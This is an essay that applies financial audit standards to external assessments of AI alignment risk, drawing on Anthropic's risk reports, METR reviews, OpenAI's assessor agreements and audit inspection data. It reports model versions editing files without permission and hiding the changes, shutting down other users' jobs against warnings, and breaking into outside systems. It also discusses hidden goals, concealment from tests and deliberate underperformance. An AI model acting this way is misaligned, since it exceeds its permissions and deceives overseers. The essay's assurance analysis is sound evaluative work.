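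An assessor could ask a developer's executives to confirm that they have disclosed every relevant test, every known incident and every change to the model since testing. METR did something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that the review depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR was unable to publish the checklist answers, so readers cannot judge them.

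### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is detailed enough to test these rules on. Anthropic published it on 7 April and corrected it three days later. The company had decided against a general release because of the model's hacking skills, but its own staff were already using the model heavily.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The threat it considered was that a model with broad access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions, and so make later disasters more likely. It examined six ways this could happen:

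- doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks
- sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research
- planting security flaws that later models could exploit
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
- running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a sustained period.

For each of these, Anthropic asked whether the model would try it and whether the attempt would succeed. Only the first question concerns propensity. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would attempt none of the six, though it was less confident than it had been about earlier models.

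Anthropic's assessment found no hidden goals, which could mean that the model had none, that it concealed them, or that the tests never triggered them. Anthropic thought concealment was unlikely because the model was poor at keeping secrets. It thought untriggered goals were less likely because it had also observed the model in real internal use. It therefore judged it significantly more likely that the model had no hidden goals than that either of the other explanations was true.

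The table sets out the main evidence on each side, including findings from Anthropic's system card for the model.

| Source of evidence | In favour of the claim | Against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | They showed no sign of lasting hidden goals after release. | Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases, so their record is less relevant. |
| Training | A key part of the monitoring system caught about 90% of the examples of cheating in a trial. | In about 8% of training episodes, an error exposed the model's private reasoning to the software that scored it, which could have affected how openly it reasons. |
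| Review before internal use | About a dozen checks over 24 hours found no evidence of lasting hidden goals. | The review missed the most concerning behaviour that Anthropic later saw. |
| Internal use | Anthropic found no clear case of the final version covering its tracks. | There were a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. |
| Ability to conceal | The model could not reliably keep a password secret in long conversations. | Its success at secret side tasks while reasoning at length rose from about 0 to 3.8%. |
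| Recognition of tests | Suppressing its awareness of tests had little effect on deception or power-seeking. | It privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set. |
| Planted faults | By Anthropic's account, its audits succeeded in every exercise before the latest. | The audit missed the fault in the latest exercise. |

Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review because the model was so capable, and did not let its staff use the model in coding agents until the review was over. Internal use began on 24 February. Early versions then did things the review had not prepared Anthropic for. One found a way to edit files without permission and took steps to keep its changes out of the files' recorded history. Another, asked to stop one evaluation job, shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite warnings to be careful.

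Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The review included too few of the long working sessions that worried the company most, partly because its automated investigator cannot easily imitate them. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, and the short deadline encouraged staff to look for blatant problems. An assessor who had signed a conclusion that day could have been right about hidden goals but badly wrong about recklessness.

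In the latest planted-fault exercise, researchers trained a model to start inserting bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit never triggered the behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring system did catch it, which is reassuring about containment but doesn't show that the audit can detect a propensity.

The earlier exercises were less successful than the summary suggests. In one, the automated audit identified only seven of ten models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, which is the first threat on Anthropic's list. If each model is counted once, Anthropic's exercises found 15 of 19 faults, or 79 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 54 to 94 per cent). That range is only a rough guide, because the exercises used different methods and some faults were much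 easier to find than others.

### Which opinion this evidence would support

Here too, Anthropic attaches no number to "very low", so an auditor would lack suitable criteria for judging it. It doesn't give numbers for the six individual threats either, and rates its reasons for discounting each one only as "moderate" or "weak". Suppose "moderate confidence" meant an 80 per cent chance that the model would attempt none of them, and suppose the safeguards stopped four attempts in five. The chance of a successful attempt would still be 4 per cent. The chance of a disaster would be lower, because Anthropic treats all six as steps towards harm, but readers can't tell how much lower.

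The claim about propensity is easier to judge. By analogy with audit rules, the evidence seems to support a qualified conclusion that Anthropic's moderate confidence is reasonable, except about harmful behaviour that appears only in circumstances its tests and internal use did not cover. The latest planted fault was of this kind. The gap is serious, but an assessor can describe it and readers can allow for it.

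Some assessors would disclaim an opinion instead, because if the model could conceal a goal throughout the assessment, the gap would affect nearly all of the evidence. Anthropic's answer relies on tests of whether the model can keep a secret, and it acknowledges that these may be unrealistically hard because the prompt contains the secret. A model with a hidden goal might find it easier to stay quiet. Anthropic also can't rule out that the model deliberately did badly on the tests. The choice between qualifying and disclaiming depends mostly on how much weight the assessor gives to the model's failure to keep a password secret in these tests.

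Anthropic disclosed most of these weaknesses and claimed only moderate confidence. Both facts support a clean conclusion, since a very uncertain estimate can still be reasonable. But disclosure doesn't replace missing evidence. If a company has lost its sales records, its auditor can't check the sales, even if the company honestly admits the loss.

Anthropic reported that the final version of the model still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes situations. An adverse conclusion would be right if Anthropic had instead claimed that the model had no harmful propensities at all.

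Anthropic later discovered that other Claude models had broken into outside systems. An assessor would have to consider this discovery before giving a new conclusion, but it does not change what the April evidence supported.

### How METR has worded its conclusions

METR uses its own ratings instead of the four audit opinions. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR rated how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence for each main claim, how good the reasoning was, and whether METR agreed. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and some sample test data, and interviewed key employees.

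METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, calling it "low" in one place and "very low" in another. They differed mainly over reasoning that a model doesn't write down. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, although it considered this unlikely.

An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Auditors also persuade companies to correct errors before publication. This improves the accounts, but readers seldom learn how many errors management originally made.

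METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR expected models to recognise artificial scenarios, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

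An auditor can accept an estimate despite doubts about one piece of evidence if the rest is sufficient. METR accepted Anthropic's other three supporting claims, including that the model would find it very difficult to do serious harm under the existing safeguards. That is good support for a claim about expected harm, but much weaker support for a claim about propensity. METR was also more confident because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident, though that is a short period given how long AI incidents can take to surface.

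Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Auditors likewise suspect further errors when they find a mistake in a sample of invoices.

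Developers sometimes revise a report while outsiders are checking it. METR (2026) therefore published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report and explained how the versions differed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and again published an original and an updated review. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) reused evidence from March, including redacted passages and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. That review concerned whether models could automate research, so it provides less information about their propensities.

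The developer's control over the published text has also varied. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit METR's later summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text. The second arrangement is closer to an audit, where management can correct facts but the auditor decides the wording. However, the Opus 5.5 summary explicitly excluded any assessment of alignment, so it does not support Anthropic's claims about that model's propensities.

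### Levels of assurance for AI

Readers of these reviews need to know how much an outside auditor checked and how much it took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At low levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly examines a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

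| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | More reliance on the company's information, with a focus on a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
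| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By these definitions, METR's reviews of Anthropic were at about AAL-1. METR saw confidential material and, in 2025, interviewed staff, but it mostly evaluated an argument and evidence that Anthropic had assembled. OpenAI's agreements of autumn 2026 include some features of AAL-2, such as access to source code and training data, but each assessor covers only a few questions.

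AAL-4 would be more demanding than a financial audit, since auditors accept that they may miss carefully concealed fraud. Even so, it would not settle whether a model has a hidden goal, because even a completely honest developer may not know. An assessor therefore needs to report both how well its tests detect hidden faults and how far it had to trust the developer.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on, and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This would suit AI better than an annual opinion, because a developer can change a model within days. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from such audits, but the paper's assessment of current practice is unflattering to them.

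### Restricted access as a scope limitation

A scope limitation occurs when auditors can't get evidence they need. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a flood destroys a warehouse before the auditor can count the stock. Limits that management imposes are more worrying, because managers may have something to hide. Under ISA 705, the auditor asks management to remove the limit, tells the board if management refuses, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor instead resigns or declines to give an opinion.

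Auditors also can't agree to such limits in advance and call the work an audit. Under ISA 210, the standard on agreeing the terms of an audit, they must refuse an engagement if the company's proposed terms would force them to disclaim an opinion, unless the law requires them to accept it.

OpenAI set limits in advance in its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, while Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) focuses on the restrictions. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider that works inside the company.

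| Assessor | What it will examine | What is known about access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions. |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI describes the scope as "less expansive" than METR's own proposal. |
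| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | It can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of OpenAI's models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish its findings. |
| Accenture | How Anthropic builds, trains and deploys its models | Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's. Standards for reporting remain unsettled. |

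A scope limitation arises when OpenAI withholds evidence that bears on the question an assessor has agreed to answer. Agreeing to a narrow question is not a scope limitation. For example, Transluce can judge whether a test is well designed without reading every message at OpenAI, as long as it limits its conclusion to the test's design.

According to thezvi, Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Training records and new experiments could largely test the first two. Official records may not be enough to test the claim about internal use, because employees may have seen incidents that were never recorded.

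Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the people Apollo most needs to hear from. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. Unless Apollo can find equivalent evidence elsewhere, it should qualify or disclaim its conclusion on internal use.

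A lack of time can limit an assessment as much as secrecy can. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. An auditor who ran out of time would have to obtain more evidence or modify the opinion, as would one whom management had denied access.

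Even an assessor with full access may be reluctant to upset a paying client. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Companies also pay their auditors, so payment alone would not disqualify Accenture, but Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. Auditor independence rules generally forbid significant business relationships of this kind, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should follow the same principle. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would make their conclusions easier to trust.

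### A specimen conclusion

A good conclusion should make clear what the assessor tested and the limits of the evidence. In the invented example below, a developer claims a violation rate of less than 0.5 per cent. The assessor finds no violations in 10,000 independent scenarios, using a grader that catches 80 per cent of them. Using the same calculation as before, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 0.04 per cent if recognising tests never affects the model's behaviour. The bound rises to about 0.4 per cent if recognising the test explains the good behaviour in nine tests out of ten.

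Both figures are below the claimed limit, so the assessor can support the claim without knowing which is right. If the developer had claimed a rate below 0.1 per cent, only the lower figure would support it, and the assessor would have to modify the conclusion. As it is, the conclusion could read:

> The developer claims that the version of this model released on 1 March takes hard-to-reverse actions without permission in fewer than 1 in 200 coding tasks. In our opinion, the evidence supports this claim for tasks of up to eight hours with the standard tools. We ran 10,000 new scenarios and found no violations. Our 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is between 0.04 and 0.4 per cent, assuming that the model's ability to recognise tests affected at most nine in ten results. The developer did not let us interview its training staff, and we give no opinion on hidden goals. This opinion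 lapses if the developer changes the model or its tools.

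## How well these procedures have worked on accounting estimates

Regulators who inspect audits find fault with the work on estimates more often than with any other part. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators asks its members each year what they found in audits by the six largest international accounting networks. In the latest survey, *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), members had examined the work on estimates in 498 audits of listed companies and found significant deficiencies in 112 of them, or 22 per cent. Tests of internal controls had the next highest rate of the 17 areas surveyed, at 14 per cent.

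An audit can have several findings. This table shows what auditors of estimates failed to do, according to the regulators that gave details.

| What the auditor failed to do well enough | Findings in 2024 | Findings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether assumptions were reasonable, including against contrary evidence | 62 | 95 |
| Test the accuracy of the data | 27 | 31 |
| Assess the risks | 21 | 25 |
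| Consider signs of bias | 4 | 10 |
| Take relevant variables into account | 9 | 4 |
| Evaluate how management had considered other assumptions | 1 | 1 |

More than half of the 2025 findings concern assumptions, and fewer than a fifth concern data. Auditors may be tempted to concentrate on data because it is easier to check than a forecast. AI assessors face the same temptation to do the straightforward work of rescoring 10,000 transcripts instead of finding out whether the model recognised that it was being tested, which is harder and matters more.

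The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports higher rates for Britain, partly because it also counts less serious findings. Inspectors had findings on impairment in 49 per cent of the inspections that covered it, on provisions in 30 per cent, and on valuations of investments and property in 29 per cent. For impairment, the most common problem was again in how auditors evaluated and challenged key assumptions. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2021), also found that deficiencies were most common in complex estimates such as impairments.

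### What a finding means

A finding about an estimate means the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, or failed to identify or deal with an error that was material or likely to be. It does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. A company may have estimated its warranty costs well even though its auditor barely looked at them.

A clean inspection doesn't show that the estimate was right either, because inspectors judge the auditor's work and have no correct value to compare the estimate with. Thirty-five of the regulators track whether their findings lead to material misstatements, but IFIAR has not tried to add these up, so its survey cannot show how often auditors catch a misleading estimate. Trials with planted faults can measure the equivalent rate for AI assessors.

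Regulators often choose to inspect audits of companies that seem risky, then concentrate on the riskiest parts of each audit, so the rate for all audits could be lower than 22 per cent. But the FRC recently added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest British firms and found no significant difference in quality. It inspected only 103 audits at those firms in total, so it could have missed a modest difference.

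IFIAR's survey may also make audits look better than they are, because it leaves out firms outside the six networks, and smaller firms may do worse. In Britain, the FRC found that 79 per cent of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements. For the 13 audits by firms outside the largest six, the figure was 46 per cent.

### Checking the parts and missing the whole

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, investigated why these problems persist by interviewing 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit complex estimates such as fair values and impairments. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to test management's own estimate, verifying its elements one at a time. As a result, they relied too much on management's process and did not critically analyse the estimate as a whole. They could miss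 when an estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with conditions outside the company. They also relied too much on specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions.

The paper identifies two root causes. Auditing standards and firms' own policies emphasised verifying management's model, and firms divided the relevant knowledge between auditors and specialists. Griffith and her co-authors argue that firms took procedures that work for accounts with little uncertainty and applied them to estimates, where they probably work less well. Inspectors' methods reinforced this practice, and firms were reluctant to change without a clearly better alternative.

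Twenty-four interviews can't show how common the habit is, and they took place before the 2018 revision. But the explanation fits later inspection results, in which unchallenged assumptions are still the largest problem. The FRC also reports that firms blame their own failures on relying on last year's work, looking for confirming evidence, and bringing in specialists and senior reviewers too late.

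Dividing an alignment assessment into method, assumptions and data, as ISA 540 suggests, could lead an assessor into the same habit. An assessor could have confirmed every detail of the coding tests behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card without asking whether the low rates of overreach were consistent with OpenAI's records of agents using an unauthorised message board.

Specialists create a similar risk, because one person may understand the model's internal computations while another knows its training history. If training rewarded the model for concealing mistakes, and its computations show signs of concealment, each fact makes the other more worrying. At least one person on the team should know enough about both to notice the connection.

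Some evidence suggests that auditors can learn to do better. *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that put auditors into a deliberative mindset, meant to encourage them to think more broadly and draw on a variety of sources. These auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates. The experiment does not show that the effect would hold during a busy audit season, but an AI assessor could try something similar with little effort, such as having one team member argue that the developer's claim is false.

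### Long-term contracts at Carillion

Carillion was a British construction and services company that depended on long-term contracts. In March 2017, its auditor, KPMG, gave a clean opinion on its 2016 accounts. In July, Carillion announced that it was writing down its contracts by 845 million pounds, and it collapsed the following January. The FRC fined KPMG 21 million pounds in 2023 for failures that included gathering too little evidence and not challenging management enough.

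A hypothetical contract shows why this kind of estimate is easy to verify badly. A builder will receive 200 million for a hospital and expects it to cost 180 million. After spending 90 million, it treats the job as half finished and records half of the expected profit, or 10 million. If finishing the hospital will cost another 130 million instead of 90 million, the total cost will be 220 million and the builder will lose 20 million. It has to record that whole loss immediately, so its accounts are wrong by 30 million.

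| | Management's forecast | Realistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | 90m | 90m |
| Cost to finish | 90m | 130m |
| Total cost | 180m | 220m |
| Profit or loss to record now | 10m profit | 20m loss |

An auditor could match every invoice to the 90 million already spent, confirm the 200 million price with the customer, and check the arithmetic. All of these tests would pass, because the error is entirely in the forecast of the remaining costs. To find it, the auditor would have to compare that forecast with site engineers' reports, delays, and cost overruns on similar contracts.

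Some of Carillion's losses may have become foreseeable only after March, so the write-down alone does not prove that the audit was bad. The case against KPMG was about the work it did at the time. The older version of ISA 540, which applied to that work, already required auditors to evaluate whether significant assumptions were reasonable. The main failure was therefore in carrying out the procedure, and rewriting the standard alone would not have prevented it.

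In an AI assessment, the model's future use corresponds to the unfinished half of the hospital, and the test results correspond to the invoices. Those results can all be accurate without showing what the model will do in longer tasks or with more powerful tools. An assessor should spend at least as much effort on forecasting that behavior as on the existing results.

### Problems found and figures left alone

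Auditors who find a problem with an estimate may still not get it changed. Cannon and Bedard (2017), in *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*, collected data on individual audits involving fair values with high uncertainty and subjective, complex assumptions. The data covered each audit from risk assessment to final adjustments. Valuation specialists' procedures were the most productive at identifying problems. Auditors discussed an adjustment with the client more when they had identified more problems and when they remained more concerned after testing.

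But companies seldom recorded an adjustment. Only better supporting evidence and a wider spread of problems explained the adjustments that reduced profit. An auditor's remaining concerns were apparently enough to prompt a discussion but not to change the accounts.

Wide ranges probably explain part of this. *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty* (Eilifsen, Hamilton and Messier, 2017) cites Cannon and Bedard, among others, for the finding that the range of reasonable values can exceed materiality, sometimes several times over. Management can then calculate its figure badly and still land inside the range, so the auditor has no misstatement to correct. Because the weakness is in the procedure, a more diligent auditor could not always overcome it.

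AI assessors should expect the same difficulty. If the probability of a hidden goal could be anywhere from 0.1 to 18 per cent, a developer can accept every criticism of its evidence and still defend its claim that a hidden goal is "very unlikely". An assessor would have more influence if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what to do when the range is too wide, such as delay the release or limit the model's permissions.

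Readers may not know how to use the disclosures meant to help them when an estimate remains uncertain. In an experiment, Eilifsen and colleagues showed investors how far a fair value could move if its assumptions changed. Some investors saw a small range and others saw one about 15 times as wide. Those who saw the small range rated the estimate as more reliable than those who saw the wide one, but only if they also knew the auditor's materiality threshold. Investors who received only a description in words rated the estimate as less reliable than those who received numbers.

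Even the investors who recognised that an estimate was unreliable were no less willing to invest. They strongly preferred the company with less uncertainty only when they could compare the two side by side. By analogy, an assessor who reports an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on a model's violation rate should also state what rate would be unacceptable, and give the upper bounds for other models if comparable tests exist.

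### Whether the 2018 revision helped

The simplest comparison uses the rate of findings on estimates in IFIAR's surveys. The two earliest figures below come from FM Magazine's *Global audit inspection findings show modest improvement*.

| Survey | Share of inspected audits with a finding on estimates |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2017 | 29% |
| 2021 | 19% |
| 2022 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18% |
| 2024 | 16% |
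| 2025 | 22% |

The large fall seems to have come too early for the revised standard to explain it. For most companies, the new rules first applied to accounts for 2020, which auditors signed in 2021. Inspection results take time to reach IFIAR, so most audits in the 2021 survey probably followed the old rules. The rate has since stayed between 16 and 22 per cent.

A steady rate does not prove the revision failed, because inspectors now judge auditors against more demanding requirements and the work may have improved. The mix of audits also changes each year, so IFIAR warns against reading much into annual movements. Better auditing of loan losses was one of the revision's main aims. At banks and insurers whose failure could endanger the financial system, the rate for loan losses fell from 30 per cent in the 2022 survey to 12 per cent in 2025, but the latest figure represents only three of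 26 audits.

The IAASB's post-implementation review asked people who use or enforce the standard for their views, in a consultation that closed in June 2026. The FRC replied that the standard had largely achieved its purpose, with improvements in risk assessment, scepticism, retrospective reviews and documentation. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body that consulted more than 30 people and organisations, agreed, and added that tougher questions from auditors had led companies to improve their own processes and supporting records. EFAA, a European federation of accountants serving smaller businesses, also thought the standard was working, but said that some auditors find it burdensome for simple estimates.

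These respondents are part of the system they are judging. The FRC issues the British edition of the standard and inspects the firms that use it, while ACCA and EFAA represent accountants. ACCA acknowledges that its evidence of better financial reporting is mainly anecdotal, and that other changes, such as new accounting rules, may explain some of the improvement.

The respondents were more specific about what remains difficult. ACCA listed complex models, auditors' own estimates and ranges, and identifying evidence that contradicts management's figure. The FRC relayed a complaint that auditors don't know whether to do the final "stand back" evaluation for every estimate, only for complex ones, or for estimates in general. This uncertainty matters because stepping back is the most direct remedy for the piecemeal checking that Griffith and her co-authors described.

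The IAASB could gather more information, change the standard, publish more guidance or do nothing. EFAA wants practical examples and opposes a fundamental rewrite of the standard. ACCA also prefers guidance, but would accept narrow amendments on how much work simple estimates require.

### Faults in the standard and faults in using it

The FRC says inspectors commonly find that auditors are not sceptical enough. It does not mainly blame the wording of ISA 540, and thinks firms may need to do more to build a culture of challenge. ACCA, by contrast, thinks auditors are generally sceptical but have trouble documenting it. Inspection findings cannot easily settle this disagreement, because an inspector who finds no record of a challenge can't be certain whether the auditor made one.

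*The Gap between Auditing Experts' Performance and Regulatory Expectations* reports that audit firms and the PCAOB have often disagreed because standards are ambiguous and fair values require judgement. Based on audit partners' views, it suggests that inspection culture may have unintended consequences for audit quality. Partners have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but auditors who fear an inspection might well put more effort into defensible paperwork than into difficult questions.

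British inspection results help to separate faults in the standards from faults in how firms apply them. At least 89 per cent of inspected audits at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC needed no more than limited improvements, compared with 50 per cent at BDO. All five firms work under the same standards and answer to the same regulator, the FRC, so much of the difference probably comes from how they carry out their audits. However, the FRC cautions against comparing firms directly, and some firms' clients may be harder to audit than others'.

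Yet the FRC reported findings on impairment at all five firms and at Forvis Mazars, the other firm in its largest six. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation when even the strongest firms have trouble with the same task. Impairment depends on long-range forecasts that nobody can verify, and ISA 540 lets auditors rely on testing management's process without making an estimate of their own.

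AI assessors need different remedies for the two kinds of fault. To avoid the procedural weakness, they could require at least one test that does not start from the developer's own work whenever a claim affects whether a model is safe to release. To address weaknesses in execution, a second assessor could examine the working files and repeat a sample of the judgements. Assessors should record their challenges as they make them, including those that turned up no problem, so that the second assessor can check whether a question was answered well or never asked.
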